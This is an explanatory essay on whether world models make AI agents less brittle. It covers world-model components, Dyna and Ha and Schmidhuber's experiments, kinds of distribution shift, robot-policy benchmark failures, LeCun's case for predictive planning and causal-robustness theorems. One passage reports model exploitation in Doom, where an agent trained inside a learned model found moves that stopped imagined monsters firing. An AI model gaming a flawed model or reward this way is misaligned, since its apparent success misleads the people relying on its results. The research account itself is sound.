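# Do World Models Make AI Systems Less Brittle?

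## What a world model is, and what it means for an AI system to be brittle

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. People have something like one in their heads. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Anyone who sees it can infer that there is a pool below the edge of the picture, predict the splash, and work out what would happen if the pool were empty.

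Many researchers expect such a predictor to make AI systems less brittle. Systems often do very well under the conditions they trained on, then fail after a change that a person would barely notice, such as a moved cup or a different camera angle. An agent that can work out the consequences of its actions should presumably cope better. That may be right, but it combines several claims, and they are hard to test because people use both "world model" and "brittle" loosely.

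### Agents, policies and the parts of a world model

A courier robot, for example, might carry parcels across a town laid out as a grid. At each step, the robot receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and takes an action *a*, such as moving one square north. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. One image rarely shows everything that matters (a parked van can hide a pedestrian), so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy over the task and the whole history of observations and actions. A reward is a number that measures progress on the task.

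A world model for this robot typically has three parts:

- An encoder, *s* = E(*o*), compresses the observation into a compact internal code, the latent state *s*.
- A predictor, *s′* = P(*s*, *a*), takes the latent state and a possible action and outputs the next latent state.
- A scoring part rates the predicted states. It may output a reward, a value (the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward) or a goal cost (the distance between the predicted latent state and that of the goal).

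Feeding *s′* back into the predictor with another action gives the next state, and repeating this produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. An early error carries over into every later prediction. Many designs add a memory of earlier observations, some randomness (since one action can have several outcomes) and a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures.

Low prediction error does not by itself make a good world model. In Zhu's extreme case, an encoder outputs the same code for every image, so the predictor is always right but the agent learns nothing from its predictions.

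Separating the predictor from the score is useful in practice because the predictor can be reused when the goal changes. The streets are the same whoever ordered the parcel, so a new address changes the goal cost but not P. Oh treats this reuse as a main advantage of world models, because knowledge of how the environment works still applies when the reward changes, whereas a policy trained for one task must be retrained.

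### Explicit and implicit, model-based and model-free

An explicit world model is a separate component that can be queried, for example to predict what happens if a robot turns left. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge held inside a policy or a sequence model, with no separate part to query. Zhu cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of game moves, in which researchers found internal representations of the game's world.

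Model-free agents learn a policy or values directly from experience, while model-based agents also learn or use a world model. Despite the name, a model-free agent may well have an implicit world model.

Researchers use the term even more broadly. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, a world model is often just a learned transition function plus a reward predictor, while elsewhere in AI the term covers general-purpose simulators, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues note in *World Models* (2026). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates models that serve understanding from models that serve prediction, and puts understanding first. The predictive sense is more useful for questions about brittleness because researchers can check a prediction against what happened.

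Recent work often uses three abbreviations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that starts from a model pretrained on images and text and learns to output motor commands. A plain VLA trains on actions alone, so its training doesn't require it to predict what the camera will show next. A world-action model (WAM) is a robot policy that usually starts from a pretrained video generator and learns to predict future observations together with actions. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a WAM tends to be stronger than a VLA on physical dynamics and weaker on language and reasoning. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts future latent states rather than pixels, so it doesn't have to reproduce irrelevant visual detail. JEPAs risk learning the constant code described above, which some designs counter with an extra term in the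 training objective.

### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers were using predictive models long before neural networks became practical. In a standard textbook problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise: *s′* = A*s* + B*a* + noise. If the engineer knows the matrices A and B and the cost is quadratic, they can calculate the best controller. If A and B are unknown, the engineer can estimate them from recorded trajectories, which is called system identification. In model predictive control, the controller uses the model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. Much planning with world models uses the same loop, with a neural network in place of A and B.

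In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an added module, the "world model", that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Richard Sutton presented his Dyna architectures around the same time. His *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes an agent that alternates real steps with hypothetical ones. On a real step, the agent acts, observes the outcome, and updates its world model and its policy. On a hypothetical step, it acts inside the world model and updates the policy as though the outcome were real. In a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal, an agent that took 100 hypothetical steps for each real one had generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, the agent learned only the last move before the goal from its first trip, and learning was far slower.

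*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) started the modern wave of this work by applying the idea to raw images. Its agent had three parts: a vision network V that compressed each frame, a recurrent network M that predicted the next compressed frame, and a small controller C that chose the action. V and M were trained on 10,000 episodes of random play, without any reward signal. In a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks, C had only 867 parameters. When C received both the compressed frame and M's internal state, it scored 906 on average, above the 900 needed to solve the game. With the compressed frame alone, it scored 632, or 788 with an extra layer added to C.

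Some of the gain in that comparison may come from memory rather than prediction, because a single frame doesn't show speed and M's internal state carries information from earlier frames. The comparison also didn't test brittleness, since the test tracks came from the same generator as the training tracks.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's other experiment, the task was to dodge fireballs in the video game *Doom*, and the score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They trained C entirely inside M's predictions and then moved it to the real game. A "temperature" setting controlled how random M's predictions were. When trained at a low temperature of 0.10, C scored 2,086 inside the model but 193 in the game, slightly worse than random play at 210. When trained at 1.15, it scored 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the game, above the 750 that counts as a solution.

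The failures had two causes. At the lowest temperature, M's monsters never fired, so C had nothing to learn from. In other early runs, C found ways of moving that stopped M's monsters from shooting, or put out fireballs as they formed. This is called model exploitation, where a policy or planner favours actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, says "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network." Extra randomness made the errors harder to exploit, but too much made the imagined game too hard to learn from, and at a temperature of 1.30 the score in the real game fell back to 753.

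### What counts as brittle

A system is brittle if it loses much of its performance after a change that leaves the task solvable and would cause a competent person little trouble. An AI courier isn't brittle just because it fails when every road into the district is flooded, or when nobody has told it the new address.

Robot policies can be very brittle. Kadam and Parsa report that two well-known vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, succeed on more than 90% of trials in LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, but on none when the tester moves the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded on 38% of trials in one set of tasks.

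Such a difference between training and test conditions is called a distribution shift. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts shifts by the part of the problem that varies: the observations, the dynamics, the starting states or the reward. In this scheme, these stay fixed within an episode, so a change partway through a task needs a separate category.

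| Kind of shift | What changes | For the courier robot |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | How the situation looks | Dusk, rain on the lens, repainted houses |
| Physics or layout | What an action leads to | Ice on the road, a closed street |
| Unfamiliar states | Where the agent finds itself | A start in a district absent from training |
| New goals | What counts as success | A new address, or "avoid the school" |
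| Change in mid-task | Any of these, during the task | A street that closes after the robot sets out |

These categories can overlap. A closed street looks different as well as blocking the way, and it may push the robot into districts it has never seen. The difficulty also depends on how far the new conditions are from those in training. A robot that trained in light and heavy rain should handle moderate rain easily. A robot that trained in rain by day and on dry roads by night has experienced both rain and darkness, but never together. Snow is outside its training range altogether, which makes it out-of-distribution in the strict sense.

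Researchers have not studied these kinds equally. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting states and 29 the observations, but only 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone. This is because it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics. Unfortunately, one would expect a predictor of consequences to help most with changes in physics and layout.

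### How to measure it

Zero-shot robustness is how well a system performs after a change without further learning, and adaptation is how fast it recovers when learning is allowed. The distinction is slightly unclear because a policy with memory can adjust its behaviour within an episode while its parameters stay fixed, which Kirk and colleagues count as zero-shot.

Four measures are in common use, and they can disagree. Suppose two courier systems face the same road closures (the figures are invented):

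| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success before the change | 90% | 40% |
| Success after the change | 60% | 20% |
| Loss in percentage points | 30 | 20 |
| Share of earlier successes lost | 33% | 50% |
| Deliveries needed to regain the old level | 400 | 50 |

System A performs better after the change and keeps a larger share of its successes. System B loses fewer points and recovers eight times as fast, although its old level was also much easier to regain. Advocates of either system could therefore cite an accurate number to claim that theirs is more robust.

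The loss in points is the easiest of the four to misread. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random loses nothing, because it already performed badly before the change. They recommend judging systems mainly by performance under the test conditions and using the loss as a supplement, for instance where a user cares more about avoiding surprises than about the average result. The problem mostly goes away when two systems start from similar levels, so a comparison of agents with and without a world model is easiest to interpret when both did about equally well before the change.

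### A courier and a closed road

The courier can reach one customer by a 10-step route or a 14-step route. Both were open throughout training, but roadworks now block the short one just after its sixth square, out of sight of the depot.

A fixed policy that has learned the short route walks six steps, reaches the barrier and pushes against it until the battery runs out, so its success rate falls from 100% to zero.

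Suppose the robot now has a world model and a planner, but the model has not been updated since before the roadworks. The planner compares the 10-step route with the 14-step route and picks the shorter one. At the barrier it plans again. The model still predicts that the next step forward will work, so continuing appears to take 4 steps and going round appears to take 20 (6 back, then 14). The planner's arithmetic is correct, but it picks forward every time it replans, so the success rate is also zero.

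With a corrected model, the same planner takes the long route from the start and arrives in 14 steps. If the robot has to discover the closure, the first delivery takes 27 steps: 6 out, 1 failed push, 6 back, and 14 along the long route. Every later delivery takes 14 steps.

So the two planners have the same parts and differ only in whether the model is right. A policy with no world model could also pass this test if its training had included closed roads and it had learned to turn around when stuck. A successful detour is therefore weak evidence that the system used a world model.

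Sutton ran an experiment like this, in which three Dyna agents learned a maze with a short path. After 1,000 steps, he blocked that path and opened a longer one. All three agents had a learned world model and took ten hypothetical steps for each real one. Two found the new path after about 800 further steps. The third, which used an older learning rule, collected almost no reward after the change.

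An outdated model can also make the world look worse than it is. Once the roadworks end, a courier whose model still marks the short route as closed will keep taking 14 steps indefinitely, because no failure will prompt it to check the short route again. When Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze his agents had already learned, only one of them found it. That agent received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time, which slightly lowered its rate of reward while the maze stayed the same. Sutton's follow-up paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect" and presents planning with them as part of the design.

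### Four ways a world model might help

"World models make agents robust" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A world model can give a policy better features. Learning to predict changes what a network's encoder represents, and a policy that reads the resulting latent state may be less sensitive to surface detail. If the courier's latent state includes the position of barriers but not the colour of the sky, dusk should impair its driving less. This benefit doesn't require the agent to simulate the future when it acts, and the agent in the car-racing experiment didn't.

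A world model can also generate simulated experience for training a policy, as in Dyna and the later Dreamer algorithm. This lets the policy practise situations that would be slow or dangerous to meet in reality. A courier could practise handling street closures before any occur, provided its model can simulate them.

When an agent plans, it uses its world model to compare the predicted consequences of several courses of action before it acts, for example by searching over action sequences. It can therefore pursue a new goal, such as reaching a new address, without retraining. This is the mechanism most people have in mind, but it fails when the world model is out of date, like an old map.

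The last way a world model could help is by letting an agent notice change. Suppose the courier's model predicts the seventh square, but the camera still shows the sixth. Ha and Schmidhuber observe that poor predictions mark the parts of the world an agent does not yet know, and an agent can also use such a mismatch to detect that a familiar street has changed. But a stuck wheel or a frozen camera would produce the same mismatch, and the courier should not change its map in either case.

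## Where the brittleness of current systems is thought to come from

Whether a world model would make a system less brittle depends on why the system breaks. If a policy fails because it cannot predict the results of its actions, a world model supplies that ability, but if it fails because its training data covered too little, a world model trained on the same data will probably fail in the same places. Researchers have offered at least six explanations for brittleness. Much of the recent evidence comes from simulated robot tasks, where it is easy to change one thing at a time.

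### How badly robot policies break

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took the simulated LIBERO tasks and varied seven things separately: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the image. They tested ten VLAs, six of which succeeded in more than 90% of trials on the original tasks. A selection of the results, as success rates in percent:

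| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose hurt performance the most. Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, but that slightly understates the ones that moved the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance. A person steering the arm would still manage the task, so the policies count as brittle.

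Some of the apparent strengths turned out to be weaknesses. Several policies coped well when unfamiliar objects appeared on the table but did much worse when the target object moved, which suggests that they had learned where it usually sits. Rewording the instruction also did fairly little harm, so Fei and colleagues tried deleting it. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to go for the original object, so rewording had done little harm because the policy was ignoring the instruction.

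The 2025 scores are out of date. The best of the original ten policies succeeded 69.6% of the time on the full benchmark's 10,030 altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a newer policy, ABot-M0, which was not trained on altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a WAM that reaches 96.2% from new starting poses, although camera shifts and large rearrangements still lower its success rate.

Newer benchmarks show many other ways these systems can fail. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 disturbances at three strengths to the camera image, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own joints (proprioception), its motor commands or the scene. Every disturbed trial has an undisturbed counterpart with the same task and random seed. Seven VLAs succeeded in 79–97% of undisturbed trials and 40–63% of disturbed ones.

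The disturbances varied a lot in how much harm they did. On average, the policies kept the following shares of their undisturbed success rate:

| Disturbance | Share of success kept |
|---|---|
| Part of the image blocked | 33% |
| Noise in the reported position of the robot's hand | 39% |
| Delayed motor commands | 48% |
| Changed object motion | 70% |
| An irrelevant object added | 78% |

Changes in how objects move, where a world model should help most, were among the least harmful disturbances. Blocked views and delays did more harm, and a predictor could help with both by using earlier frames to estimate where a hidden object is, or by estimating where the arm will be when a late command arrives. The ranking is rough because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a blocked view with that of a change in physics.

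*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces new tasks for six abilities, such as spatial reasoning, each with an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution version. Twelve VLAs averaged 32.9% on the in-distribution versions and 7.2% on the out-of-distribution ones. SimpleVLA-RL, with a reported 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% overall. Scores were low even on the in-distribution versions, so much of this failure comes from unfamiliar tasks in general. The paper also tested combined disturbances, and the average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three. Tests that change one thing at a time therefore probably make policies look more robust than they would be in real use.

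### Explanations that start from the training

A network can come to rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures that follow this pattern, but gets them wrong when the shapes swap corners, because it has learned position and ignored shape. The failures on displaced targets in LIBERO-Plus look like the same problem in a much larger system.

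D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute brittleness more to chance. Many different rules can fit the training data equally well, and which one a network learns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images but differed far more on corrupted ones. LIBERO-MOR provides a looser parallel. The policies GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed trials, but in 57% and 50% of disturbed ones, respectively. Those two also differ in design, so the comparison shows only that ordinary scores are a poor guide to robustness.

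Learning by imitation adds a problem called causal confusion. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the light can use it to predict braking, and may never learn to look for pedestrians. When the imitator drives by itself, the light stays off until the imitator brakes, so it doesn't brake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), who use this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving an imitator more information can make it drive worse. They addressed the problem by training policies that rely on different sets of possible causes, then choosing between them with a few trial runs or questions to the expert.

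Current robot policies may have a similar problem with proprioception. Like the brake light, the arm's current position is a good predictor of the demonstrator's next action. When Chen and colleagues removed proprioception at the strongest setting, three of the seven VLAs kept 7% or less of their undisturbed success rate, while the other four did about as well as at the mildest setting. Causal confusion could explain the collapse, but so could the loss of an input those three policies legitimately needed.

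Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, trace brittleness to uncertainty that the agent never had to deal with in training. Even if an agent sees everything that matters in each training environment, it has seen only a few environments, so it can't be sure how a new one works. It should therefore maximise its expected reward averaged over all the environments that its training experience leaves possible, weighted by how likely each one is given that experience. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a task in which the agent can't observe the full state. Ordinary training instead maximises the average over the training environments alone.

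The two problems can have very different solutions. In one example, an agent must name the item in a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess. It can memorise the training pictures, so the best policy in training always gives one confident answer. If that answer is wrong for a new picture, the policy repeats it until time runs out, whereas a better policy would move on to its second choice.

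Recent results suggest that systems do much better when they can try something else after a failure. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes RoboDawn, in which a general vision-language model controls a robot. With one demonstration per task, RoboDawn's success rate rose from 31.2% to 47.2% when the limit on commands increased from 60 to 240. The paper attributes the improvement to recovery from failures.

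The simplest explanation is that policies fail in situations missing from their training data. *MotorMind* (2026) describes robot policies as bounded by the coverage of the robot actions they trained on. Adding the missing data does help, as this explanation predicts. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied trajectories, which raised its success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate with the camera moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Xiao and colleagues diagnosed the weaknesses of π0.5 and added data aimed at them, which improved its score under one combination of disturbances by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points from training on the single-factor data from LIBERO-Plus.

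But more data doesn't help with everything. In the experiment by Fei and colleagues, success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed but changed the robot's hardware and setup, for example by changing the table height or weakening the motors. Average success fell from 93% to 51% at the highest severity. Training on altered images did not protect against faults that left the images unchanged. Training data therefore has to cover the specific thing that changes, which is a serious limitation when nobody knows in advance what that will be.

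### LeCun's diagnosis: no foresight

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks current systems are brittle mainly because of how they work. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed agents built around a "configurable predictive world model". He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build such systems, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

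LeCun's slides *World Models: Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) contrast agents that plan using a world model with agents that map the current state straight to an action. He says agents based on language models work in the second way. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said at the lecture that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous.

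The argument is strongest for situations that were not in the demonstrations. A direct policy will still output an action there, but its training did nothing to make that action a good one, and the policy has no way to check it. A planner can compare possible actions, using what it learned from other tasks about how the world responds.

LeCun points to people as evidence that this is possible. A ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher without practice, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks text can't provide the necessary knowledge. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has received a similar amount of data through the optic nerves, about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, based on 16,000 waking hours at roughly 2 million bytes a second.

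LeCun's proposal is narrower than the phrase "world model" suggests. He wants a JEPA that predicts the effects of actions, used with model predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the part that scores its predictions. His slides say a world model should not be a video generator, because a generator has to predict every detail, including many that are unpredictable.

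The comparison with children supports the thin-coverage explanation at least as well as it does LeCun's, because a 17-year-old learning to drive has already spent years watching cars, roads and pedestrians. The byte counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so a byte from the optic nerve probably carries much less new information than a byte of text.

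Robot benchmark results since then count against part of his argument. In the April lecture, he called systems that manipulate language "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". By November, general models were leading RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes software that lets OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot. It had a success rate of 57.7% without demonstrations or practice on the tasks. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9%. RoboDawn scored 35.7% without a demonstration, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, a robot policy trained on the benchmark's full training set.

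These systems also seem less brittle. In the *Auriga Technical Report*, Auriga's success rate fell from 52.3% in standard scenes to 45.6% in randomised ones, while that of learned policies fell by as much as 33.9%. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra's individual actions across 12 benchmarks. The model recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions by the end of the trial, and half of its successful trials included at least one failure. Acting on the wrong object accounted for only 0.2% of its failed actions.

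LeCun's defenders can point to what the models still get wrong. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that nine general models tested with a simulated humanoid put no laundry into a washing machine and racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that Astra did well on RoboDojo's "book smarts" tasks and badly on precise ones, while the strongest specialised policies did the opposite. A different mix of tasks could have changed the ranking.

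To test where the difficulty lies, the StellarEdge AI team let GPT-6 Astra move objects directly along a path it specified, without using the arm. It succeeded in 76.2% of trials, compared with 22.5% when it used the arm and the benchmark's reference controls. So the model usually identified what should go where. Du and colleagues found that three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly off in depth or to one side. These failures seem to come mostly from poor measurement of where things are, which better foresight wouldn't correct.

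Auriga's design gives LeCun some support, however. Before the arm moves, the software pauses the simulation and shows the AI model the planned path, with warnings about possible collisions. This is a simple form of planning with a world model, except that engineers wrote the world model by hand. With Auriga, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the same set of trials rose from 22.5% to 59.2%. The preview probably accounts for only a small part of that increase. Auriga's benchmark score rose from 21.5 to 26.2 over the first two rounds of development, which introduced the preview, and reached 64.0 by the twelfth, after the team added tools such as better depth measurement.

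It is also unclear whether language models lack foresight. A network that outputs actions directly can still have an implicit world model, as Othello-GPT showed, although such implicit models can be incoherent. Explicit world models can also be brittle. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and others that adjusts during planning to handle differences from its training conditions, such as changes in lighting or an object's weight.

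None of this tests LeCun's own proposal. Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did better than a WAM, InternW0-Δ, on tasks neither system had been trained on, but WAMs are built on video generators, which LeCun rejects. A fairer test would put a JEPA planner and a language model on the same robot, with the same cameras and tools.

### What each explanation predicts

The six explanations can all be partly true, and one policy may suffer from several of them. They lead to different expectations about adding a world model:

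| Explanation | Likely effect of adding a world model |
|---|---|
| Shortcut features | Little if its encoder takes the same shortcut; more if prediction forces the encoder to track what the policy ignored |
| Underspecification | Some help, since a rule must now fit the outcomes as well as the actions; many predictors will still agree in training and disagree elsewhere |
| Causal confusion | Useful if the data include varied actions and their results; expert demonstrations alone leave much the same confusion |
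| Hidden uncertainty | Little from one confident model; more from several models that can disagree, or from a memory of what has failed |
| Thin coverage | Little on the same data; more if the world model can learn from additional data |
| No foresight | Large, mainly through planning |

Thin coverage is the hardest of these for a world model to overcome. If the encoder was trained only on images of the table from one side, a new camera angle may make it place the cup 10 centimetres from its true position. The predictor then works out the consequences of reaching for the wrong position, and the planner chooses the best grasp for that position.

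One advantage of a world model here is that it can learn from recordings that don't include robot actions. LeCun's slides give the example of V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of unlabelled video. If a robot became less brittle this way, much of the improvement would come from the broader data, and a policy that could use the same video might improve as much.

The most informative test is therefore to add prediction while keeping the robot data fixed. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) did this by adding a world-modelling objective to a VLA. Average success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 71.8% to between 73.4% and 74.1%, depending on which pretrained vision network the method used. Success improved by 7 to 10 points when the camera was moved, but changed by between −3 and +1 points from new starting poses. The average gain is much smaller than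 the 12 points that Fei and colleagues got from varied data, although they started from a different policy. The result is also weak evidence for or against LeCun's claim, because an extra training objective changes what a policy represents without making it plan.

Neither more varied data nor the added objective helped much with new starting poses. Knowing how the arm responds to a command ought to be especially useful there, and ΔWAM, which builds on a predictive model, beat its nearest competitor by 6.5 points. That fits the idea that foresight was missing. But ΔWAM also changes training to give more weight to errors that bear on the robot's actions, and its paper attributes the improvement to this change.

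## What the theorems prove about robustness and world models

Two papers from Google DeepMind prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can't be robust without a model of how its world works. One concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the other concerns agents that can reach many different goals. Neither proves that giving an agent a world model makes it robust, although people sometimes cite such results as a reason to build world models into AI systems.

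The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, had a similar aim. They proved something much weaker than the idea it is famous for, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Their "model" can be a rule that gives the same response in every state, so a heater with no controls could qualify in a room that happened to need constant heating.

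### Coping with changed conditions takes causal knowledge

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision. Suppose the courier robot must choose at the depot between a short route through an underpass and a long route over a hill. Rain makes the underpass likely to flood, and the robot cannot see the sky or the underpass when it chooses.

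A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, here from rain to flooding. A causal model consists of this graph plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside. If the city pumps out the underpass, the flooding stops but the rain doesn't, because flooding doesn't cause rain. Records of how often rain and flooding occur together can't show which way the arrow runs, since they would fit either direction equally well.

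The proofs use local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as forcing it to one value or moving an object a set distance. They also use mixtures, which apply an intervention chosen at random. Regret is the expected result of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

Suppose an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks, its decisions then determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its result. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely the results vary but leaves their average unchanged. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, because otherwise the agent could make it without knowing anything about that state.

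Their proof is a procedure for calculating the model from the agent's decisions. An appendix illustrates it with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, which could be rain and flooding. Suppose an observer knows how many minutes the short route saves in each situation, but not how likely each situation is (the figures are invented):

| | Underpass clear | Underpass flooded |
|---|---|---|
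| Rain | 10 | −15 |
| Dry | 5 | −10 |

The observer wants to find *p*, the probability that the underpass floods when it rains. If the observer forces rain, the short route saves 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p* = 10 − 25*p* minutes on average. The robot takes the long route, so this number must be negative and *p* must be above 40%.

To find the exact value, the observer needs an intervention that makes the other route best. Forcing dry weather and a clear underpass will do, since the short route then always saves 5 minutes. The observer now mixes the two interventions, forcing rain with probability *q* and the dry, clear conditions otherwise. The robot takes the short route at *q* = 0 and the long one at *q* = 1, so its choice must flip somewhere in between. At that point, the two routes are equally good:

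*q*(10 − 25*p*) + 5(1 − *q*) = 0

If the choice flips at *q* = 0.5, then *p* is 60%.

The observer can repeat this while forcing the weather to be dry, to find the chance of flooding on a dry day. If that chance is 10%, rain must influence flooding. The observer can also force the underpass to be flooded or clear and solve for the chance of rain. The chance of rain is the same in both cases, so no arrow runs from flooding to rain. The observer has now worked out both the graph and the probabilities from the route choices alone. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the result and works back through their causes.

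Real agents have some regret, so their choices may not flip at exactly the optimal point. If the robot may lose up to a minute on average, its choice could flip anywhere between *q* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, and the observer's estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 53% to 70%. If it may lose only a tenth of a minute, the range narrows to 59–61%. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows linearly with regret when regret is small. The procedure can miss weak causal links but adds no false ones. In their tests on 1,000 random two-variable environments, it found the right graph about 90% of the time even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions.

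They prove the converse as well. Anyone with an approximately correct causal model can calculate a low-regret decision after any of these interventions, and for any goal that depends on the same variables. The regret grows linearly with the model's error. So in this setting, causal knowledge is necessary and sufficient for robustness.

However, the theorems assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its result. This holds for labelling an image but not for pushing a cup across a table, so the theorems don't yet cover most of robotics. Richens and Everitt expect them to extend to tasks that break this assumption, because it mainly simplifies the proofs.

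The theorems also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward, knowing that all the patients there have received a certain treatment, and must adjust without trial and error. This assumption doesn't weaken the claim that causal knowledge is necessary. An agent that copes with unannounced changes could cope equally well with announced ones by ignoring the announcements, so it must have the same knowledge. But the assumption greatly weakens the claim that causal knowledge is sufficient. With a perfect causal model, the courier can work out the best route once it knows that a street has closed, but it can't learn of the closure from the model.

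The theorems also don't cover changes that introduce new variables. If the causal model has no variable representing roadworks, the first appearance of roadworks is not an intervention on that model.

An agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Without further assumptions, the courier can't tell from a log of past rain and flooding alone which causes the other, so it can't be robust to interventions on both. The imitator that relied on the dashboard light had a similar problem, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't have solved it.

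### Reaching many goals takes knowledge of what actions do

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without an internal model of the world. Such agents therefore can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

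In their setting, actions do affect the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one exactly and can get from any state to any other. The probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a shop, collecting a parcel and returning to the depot, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal up to depth *n*, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 54% of the time.

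Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a gate opens on 30% of pushes. The courier gets a goal that it can satisfy in two ways:

- Turn left first, then push the gate 25 times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Turn right first, then push the gate 25 times and have it open more than *k* times.

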